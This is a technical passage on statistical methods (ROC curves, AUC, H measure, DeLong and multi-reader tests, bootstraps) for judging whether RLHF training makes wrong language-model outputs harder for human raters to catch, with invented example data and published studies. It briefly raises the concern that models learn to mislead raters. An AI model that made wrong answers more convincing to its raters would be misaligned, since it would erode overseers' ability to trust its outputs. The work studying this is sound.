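On a smooth curve, the cut-off with the lowest expected loss is where loosening it slightly adds as much loss through false alarms as it saves through hits. The slope of the ROC there equals c(1 − q)/[(1 − c)q]. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, this is the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the best cut-off is where the slope is 3, close to the strict end of the curve.

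At F = 0.10, the slope is 1.6 on the first of the two crossing curves and 2.9 on the second. A cut-off with F = 0.10 is therefore best for very different ratios of false-alarm harm to miss harm in the two conditions. The area weights every F equally, so it gives the same ratio a different weight in each condition. Cases where a false alarm is more than twice as harmful as a miss take up about 7% of the range of F for the first curve and about 20% for the second.

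Hand and Anagnostopoulos call this incoherent. The harm done by approving a faulty program depends on what people use the program for, so it should not change with the shape of the raters' curve. Their alternative, the *H measure*, averages the lowest achievable loss over the same distribution of c for every classifier. Researchers should choose a distribution that suits their own problem and also report the result for a standard one.

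Hand and Anagnostopoulos propose as the standard a beta distribution with parameters π₁ + 1 and π₀ + 1, where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes. Under this distribution, mistakes on the rarer class are likely to count as more serious. They state that it reduces to Hand's earlier choice, Beta(2, 2), when the classes are equal in size, but the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is flatter. Reports of an H measure should therefore state which distribution was used.

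The main reply was *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri. Hand's result assumes that users always choose the best cut-off for their costs. Flach and colleagues instead set the cut-off at the score of a randomly chosen item and treat all cost ratios as equally likely. The area is then a linear function of the expected cost, with weights that do not depend on the classifier. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later made the choice of cut-off part of the method. They advise researchers to select a cut-off rule suited to what users will know about the costs and the mix of cases, then compare the expected losses under that rule.

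Human raters set their own cut-offs, neither optimally nor at random, so neither account describes them well. Hand's objection also has little force when the area is interpreted as the chance of ranking a pair correctly, because that chance doesn't depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. But a team that wants to know which training condition will lead to less harm has to state how much harm each kind of mistake does before it can compare the conditions.

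### False alarms at the cut-off in use

A full area averages over many cut-offs that raters never use. The approvals that a study counts, or that a developer turns into rewards, come from one cut-off. In the invented data, it moves a long way while the fitted area stays constant:

| Invented data, 4 and 5 count as approval | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Binormal AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the average incorrect output | 0.52 | 0.00 |
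| False-alarm rate, F | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Share of approved outputs that are incorrect | 29% | 37% |
| H − F | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The number of incorrect outputs that raters approve rises from 60 to 100. If each approval earns the model one point, a correct output earns H points on average and an incorrect one earns F, so the reward for being correct is H − F, which falls by about a fifth. H − F is misleading as a measure of discrimination because it changes with the cut-off, but it directly measures how much the model gains by being correct. The area under the curve is misleading for that purpose.

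Many RLHF systems instead ask raters which of two outputs is better. If a rater compares one correct and one incorrect output and picks the one with the stronger evidence, the chance of picking the correct one equals the area under the complete curve. A general change in leniency would not affect the choice, because it applies to both outputs. Researchers should therefore match the measure to the kind of feedback, and for approvals they should report F, H and the cut-off as well as the area.

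A lower area, like a lower d′, can result from a change in the raters or in the outputs. If one group rates the old outputs in spring and another rates the new ones in autumn, the second group may be less careful. Mixing the outputs from both conditions in one session, without telling raters which is which, rules this out. If that is impossible, including the same reference outputs in every session can show whether the raters have changed.

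With mixed sessions, the researcher can also compare the ratings of each class directly. If the area falls because incorrect outputs receive higher ratings while the ratings of correct outputs stay the same, the incorrect outputs have become more convincing. If the ratings of correct outputs fall instead, training may have made good answers harder to recognise. Both changes can produce the same drop in area, but only the first matches the worry that models learn to mislead.

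### People's confidence in answers from language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used the area under the curve to measure how well people distinguish right from wrong answers by language models. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), shows how to apply the area to people who judge model outputs and where other measures have to supplement it, though it did not compare a model before and after training.

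The two main experiments had 301 participants, recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which Steyvers and colleagues calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers.

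In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. In the second, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only those ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. The areas were:

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanations | People, matched wording |
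|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, people did only a little better than chance. Few knew the topics well enough to check an answer. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answer, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

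The gain from matched wording is probably smaller than the table suggests. Steyvers and colleagues discarded ratings to simulate a model that matched its wording to its confidence, rather than having participants use one. They also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the area averaged 0.65 over all the boundaries they tried, compared with 0.69 for the ones they chose. The average is still above the 0.59 for the usual explanations, and differently worded explanations also gave larger areas than the usual ones in a further experiment.

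Steyvers and colleagues calculated a separate area for each participant and averaged them. Their printed formula gives credit only when a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one, and none for ties. People who answer in round numbers produce many ties, while model probabilities with several decimals produce hardly any. If the analysis followed the formula literally, it would understate how well people discriminate and exaggerate the gap between people and models. They treat 0.5 as chance, which is correct only if ties count as half, so the printed formula may be incomplete.

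The areas also depend on which questions the researchers chose. Steyvers and colleagues chose the 336 questions that people saw to cover the whole range of model confidence evenly, which meant including many on which the model was unsure. The area for GPT-4o's own confidence was 0.78 on these questions, compared with 0.85 on the full sample of 5,000 trivia questions. A comparison of two training conditions therefore needs questions of similar difficulty.

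The effect of explanation length is the most relevant finding for RLHF. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the average area was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. The statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two areas. If training taught a model to write longer explanations, people could believe more of its wrong answers even though the area changed little.

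The area under the curve does not measure people's overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of their ratings. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. For GPT-3.5, this error was 0.26 for people who read the usual explanations and 0.10 for the model's own confidence.

Together, these two measures do not give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people would have accepted at a particular level of confidence. The paper includes no ROC curves, but Steyvers and colleagues have made the individual ratings public. Anyone could use them to draw the curves and find, for example, what share of wrong answers people rated as at least 75% likely to be right.

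## How certain the comparison is

In the invented data, the trapezoidal AUC falls from 0.760 to 0.729 after training. Part of such a difference may be due to chance, because another study of the same two models would use different outputs and raters. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation.

### When every rating is independent

Suppose a different person rates each output. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error of an area θ, based on n_c correct and n_i incorrect outputs, as

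SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n_c − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_i − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_c × n_i)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random correct outputs both get higher ratings than one random incorrect output. Q₂ is the chance that one random correct output gets a higher rating than two random incorrect ones. The formula includes both because the pairs share outputs. With 200 outputs of each kind, there are 40,000 pairs, but each output appears in 200 of them. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ by θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ by 2θ²/(1 + θ), after finding that the standard error hardly depends on the shape of the evidence distributions.

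For θ = 0.76, Q₁ is 0.613, Q₂ is 0.656 and θ² is 0.578. The numerator is 0.182 + 199 × 0.035 + 199 × 0.079 = 22.9. Dividing this by 40,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.024.

The difference between two independent conditions then has a standard error of √2 × 0.024 = 0.034. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times this standard error, or about 0.095.

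| Outputs of each kind, per condition | SE of one area | SE of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.134 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.042 |

Adding outputs of only one kind reduces the standard error much less than adding both kinds. With 1,000 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, the standard error is 0.021, so 1,100 unbalanced outputs give only slightly more precision than 400 balanced ones.

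Hanley and McNeil's table of sample sizes gives 565 outputs of each kind per condition for detecting a change from 0.75 to 0.80 with 80% power. The table is for a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only. Training could make outputs easier or harder to judge, so a two-sided test is more suitable here, and it needs about 720.

The 95% interval for the drop of 0.03 in the invented data runs from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.04. A study would need about 2,000 outputs of each kind in each condition to detect a drop that small. But this drop comes from missing points at the strict end of the curve, so a larger sample would make it look more convincing without correcting the error.

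### When ratings share a rater, an output or a question

In most studies each rater judges many outputs, several raters may judge the same output, and both models answer the same questions. Compared with the formula for independent ratings, these overlaps change the correct interval for the difference as follows:

| Overlap | Correct interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters judge each output | Wider | An unusual output affects several ratings |
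| Each rater judges many outputs, all in one condition | Wider | A careless rater pulls down only that condition |
| The same raters judge both conditions | Usually narrower | A careless rater pulls down both |
| Both models answer the same questions | Usually narrower | A hard question affects both |

When several raters judge the same outputs, the standard error can be much larger than the formula gives. Suppose five raters judge each of 40 correct and 40 incorrect outputs. For the resulting 200 ratings of each kind, the formula gives a standard error of 0.024. But if the raters always agreed, they would provide no more information than one rater, and the standard error would be 0.054. Partial agreement gives a value in between. For example, if ratings of the same output have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is about 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what the formula gives, and the standard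 error is about 0.041. The extra raters reduce the standard error, but rating 200 different outputs of each kind would have reduced it more.

Overlap between the two conditions works in the researcher's favour. If r is the correlation between the two estimated areas, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), estimates r from the correlations between the paired ratings. Leaving r out makes the standard error too large, so a study can miss a real difference, as MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* states.

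### DeLong's test and Obuchowski's correction

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the test now usually used for paired curves. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the evidence distributions. Each correct output's score is the share of incorrect outputs it outranks, with ties counting as half. In the "before" data, a correct output rated 5 outranks 170 incorrect outputs and ties with 30, so it scores 185/200 = 0.925. A correct output rated 1 scores 0.15. Each incorrect output is likewise scored by the share of correct outputs that outrank it.

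Both sets of scores average 0.7595, which is the area under the curve. Their variances are 0.059 for correct outputs and 0.051 for incorrect ones. Dividing each variance by 200, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.023, close to the value from Hanley and McNeil's formula. For paired conditions, the test uses the difference between each output's two scores, much like a paired t-test. Stata's *roctab* calculates DeLong standard errors by default and offers Hanley and McNeil's as an option.

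DeLong's test treats the outputs as a random sample and the raters as fixed, so its result applies to new outputs judged by the same raters.

The test also requires each pair to have a single true status. A patient who has two scans is either ill or not, but a model can answer a question correctly before training and incorrectly after. The test therefore cannot include questions whose status differs within the pair, such as the 50 in each task that only one of Wen and colleagues' two models got right.

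Obuchowski's correction (1997) handles clustered data, where several ratings belong together, such as those for several arteries from each patient in the original example. For model outputs, the cluster could be a question or a rater. The method starts from the same scores as DeLong's test but sums them within each cluster, then estimates the variance from differences between clusters. The result applies to new questions or new raters, depending on which was used as the cluster. When raters and questions are crossed, one analysis cannot do both.

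Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides functions for one curve or two correlated curves. Each record has one true status and two ratings, and the program deletes a record if either rating is missing. It would therefore also delete questions that only one model answered correctly.

### Methods that treat raters and outputs as samples

Radiologists who compare two kinds of scan usually want conclusions that apply to patients and radiologists outside the study. In their multi-reader, multi-case studies, several radiologists (the readers) rate both kinds of scan for the same patients (the cases).

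The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method measures how much each case contributes to a reader's area by leaving that case out and recalculating. With n cases, a case's *pseudovalue* is n times the full area minus (n − 1) times the area without that case. The method then runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with condition, reader and case as factors. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* reports the main criticism, that the method treats the pseudovalues as independent although they come from overlapping data.

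The Obuchowski–Rockette method instead analyses the areas themselves, one for each reader in each condition, and allows their errors to be correlated. According to the University of Iowa's *Software Background*, the two methods are equivalent when they use the same procedures, but Obuchowski–Rockette is easier to interpret. With r raters who each judge all outputs in both conditions, the variance of the average difference is

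(2/r) × [T + E − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

T measures how much the effect of the condition varies between raters, and E is the error variance of one rater's area. Cov₁ is the covariance between errors for the same rater in different conditions, Cov₂ for different raters in the same condition, and Cov₃ for different raters in different conditions. Sharing raters or cases across conditions narrows the interval by raising Cov₁ and Cov₃, while having all raters judge the same outputs widens it by raising Cov₂. A rater's general ability does not appear because it affects both conditions equally.

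*MRMCaov for R User Guide* (Smith and Hillis, 2025) applies the method to five radiologists who rated two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a torn aorta. The average areas under the ROC curve were 0.897 and 0.941. In the formula, T + E − Cov₁ is 0.00065 and Cov₂ − Cov₃ is 0.00010, which gives a standard error of 0.021 for the difference between the areas. Even with unlimited radiologists, the standard error would not fall below √(2 × 0.00010) = 0.014, so reducing it further would require more patients.

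The same difference of 0.044 can be significant or not, depending on what the analysis treats as random:

| Analysis | To whom the result applies | SE | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases random | Similar readers and similar cases | 0.021 | −0.000 to 0.088 | 0.051 |
| Only cases random | These five readers, similar cases | 0.019 | 0.007 to 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Only readers random | Similar readers, these 114 cases | 0.015 | 0.003 to 0.085 | 0.042 |
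| Both random, data analysed as if each condition had its own cases | Similar readers and similar cases | 0.030 | −0.016 to 0.104 | 0.15 |

Of the two restricted analyses, the one that treats only the readers as random has the smaller standard error but the wider interval, because five readers are too few to estimate well how much readers vary.

The choice between treating observers as fixed or random changed published conclusions in *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, which had five observers grade image quality. On two questions, the difference between two ways of producing full-dose images was significant when the analysis treated the observers as fixed, but not when it treated them as random.

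In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) used the MRI data to plan a study that could detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power. Five readers would need 213 cases if both readers and cases were random, 166 if only readers were, and 126 if only cases were. Six readers would need 170 cases, but with three readers even 2,000 cases would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers for a conclusion about readers in general.

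Using separate readers for each condition also requires more readers and more readings. Hillis and Schartz found that eight readers judging 134 cases in both conditions were enough, for a total of 2,144 readings. With different readers in each condition, the study needed 20 readers and 2,700 readings.

The R package MRMCaov (guide for version 0.3.1, September 2025) handles trapezoidal, binormal and partial areas under the ROC curve, and accepts data in which some raters judged only some cases. A researcher could give a question's before and after outputs the same case number if they have the same true status, and separate numbers if they don't. This keeps all the outputs but ignores the link between those with separate numbers. The Obuchowski–Rockette approach also remains in use. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* applied it in R, treating both readers and cases as random.

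### Why resampling single ratings fails

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each. It suits studies of model outputs because it can keep questions whose two outputs differ in true status. But drawing ratings individually treats them all as independent.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, shows how much this can understate the variance. In his model, each rating is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the row (here the rater), an effect of the column (the output) and remaining noise. If the three sources have variances A, B and E, the variance of the average over N ratings is

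(ν_A × A + ν_B × B + E)/N

Here ν_A is the average number of ratings from the same rater as a given rating, including that rating, and ν_B is the corresponding average for ratings of the same output. Drawing single ratings gives about (A + B + E)/N, as if ν_A and ν_B were both 1.

The false-alarm rate F is an average of zeros and ones, so the formula applies to it. If F = 0.30, the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose raters account for 10% of this, outputs for 30% and noise for the rest. If ten raters all judge the same 40 incorrect outputs, ν_A is 40 and ν_B is 10. The variance of F is then (40 × 0.021 + 10 × 0.063 + 0.126)/400 = 0.0040, and its standard error is 0.063. Drawing single ratings, which treats all 400 as independent, gives a standard error of only 0.023.

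A 95% interval for F should therefore run from about 0.18 to 0.42. Drawing single ratings would give an interval of 0.26 to 0.34, and intervals this narrow would contain the true rate only about half the time.

Other ways of collecting 400 ratings do better, as the second column shows:

| Design | Correct SE of F | Drawing single ratings | Drawing raters and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, the same 40 outputs | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.066 |
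| 10 raters, 40 different outputs each | 0.051 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| 40 raters, 10 different outputs each | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.045 |

The last column comes from Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap, which draws raters and outputs separately. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh (2000) that no bootstrap can be exact when rows and columns cross. The pigeonhole version usually makes intervals slightly too wide. The error is larger in the last row, where each output has only one rating and each rater only ten. Drawing only raters, and keeping all of each rater's outputs, would give 0.031 in that row.

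When the same raters judge both conditions, some of their leniency cancels out of the difference in F. Resampling individual ratings therefore understates the uncertainty of that difference less than it understates the uncertainty of F in a single condition.

### A bootstrap for the difference between conditions

When several raters judge each question, the steps are as follows:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, with replacement. If each condition had its own raters, draw them separately for each.
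2. Draw as many questions as the study had, with replacement. Keep the outputs from before and after training together. If the study selected questions by which model got them right, draw within those groups, so that each new data set has the same mix.
3. Multiply the two counts. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the example of a participant drawn twice and an item drawn three times. Each of their shared rows then enters the new data set six times.
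4. Rebuild both curves from the new data, estimating s and the cut-offs again, and subtract one area from the other.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The interval must be for the difference between the two conditions, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. With 200 outputs of each kind, for example, independent areas of 0.76 and 0.69 differ significantly, but their intervals overlap between 0.71 and 0.74.

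Some of the new data sets may be too sparse for a binormal fit. Dropping them would bias the interval, because they tend to be the ones in which raters did unusually well. A researcher can instead merge rating steps in the same way for every data set, or use the trapezoidal AUC, which can always be computed.

These steps don't account for chance differences between training runs. Training the same model again with different random settings might produce more or less misleading outputs. With one model per condition, the interval applies only to those two models, however many raters and questions the study has. A claim about the training method needs several training runs. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the separate draws to three or more crossed factors, so training runs could be one of them, but two or three runs would be too few to estimate their variation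 reliably.

### When each rater supplies few ratings

Drawing a separate curve for each rater avoids the problems of pooling, but the area under a single rater's curve can be very imprecise. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, an area of 0.76 has a standard error of 0.077.

Averaging the raters' areas recovers nearly all of this precision. If ten equally good raters each judge 20 different outputs of each kind, their average area has a standard error of 0.077/√10 = 0.024, the same as one pooled curve with 200 of each. Forty raters with five of each would give 0.025. Averaged trapezoidal areas are therefore a sound choice even when the individual curves are too ragged to interpret. Each rater needs at least one correct and one incorrect output in each condition, and raters who judged more outputs should probably get more weight.

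Separate binormal fits are impractical with so few ratings. The alternatives are a hierarchical model, such as the one Morey and colleagues propose, and a pooled fit. The slope of a pooled fit can mislead because pooling alone can make a curve asymmetric. Bootstrapping shows how much the slope varies from sample to sample but does not remove this bias.

### How precisely a study can measure s

A study would need a standard error of 0.2/2.80 = 0.07 to distinguish a true slope of 0.8 from 1 with 80% power. The standard error was about 0.10 with 200 outputs of each kind, so reaching 0.07 would require about 400 of each.

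Detecting a change in s between conditions takes even more data. With 200 outputs of each kind per condition, the change has to be about 0.4 to be detectable, for instance from 0.8 to 1.2. Detecting a change of 0.2 takes about 800 outputs of each kind per condition. If the two conditions can share one slope, its standard error falls to about 0.07 without any new ratings.

The MRI data show how unstable individual slopes can be. Five radiologists each read two kinds of scan, giving ten binormal fits. Nine had slopes between 0.20 and 0.64. In the tenth, the radiologist separated the patients so well that there were no usable points inside the plot, and the program returned an area of exactly 1.

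The choice of model can affect the slope more than the area. Smith and Hillis also fitted a proper model to the same ratings. For one radiologist's ratings of the second kind of scan, the ordinary binormal slope was 0.45, while the proper model's parameters correspond to a slope of 0.12. In the ordinary fit, the radiologist's performance came mainly from a difference in average evidence between healthy and ill patients. In the proper fit, the two averages were almost the same, and the performance came from a difference in spread. The areas were still close, at 0.935 for the ordinary model and about 0.926 for the proper model.
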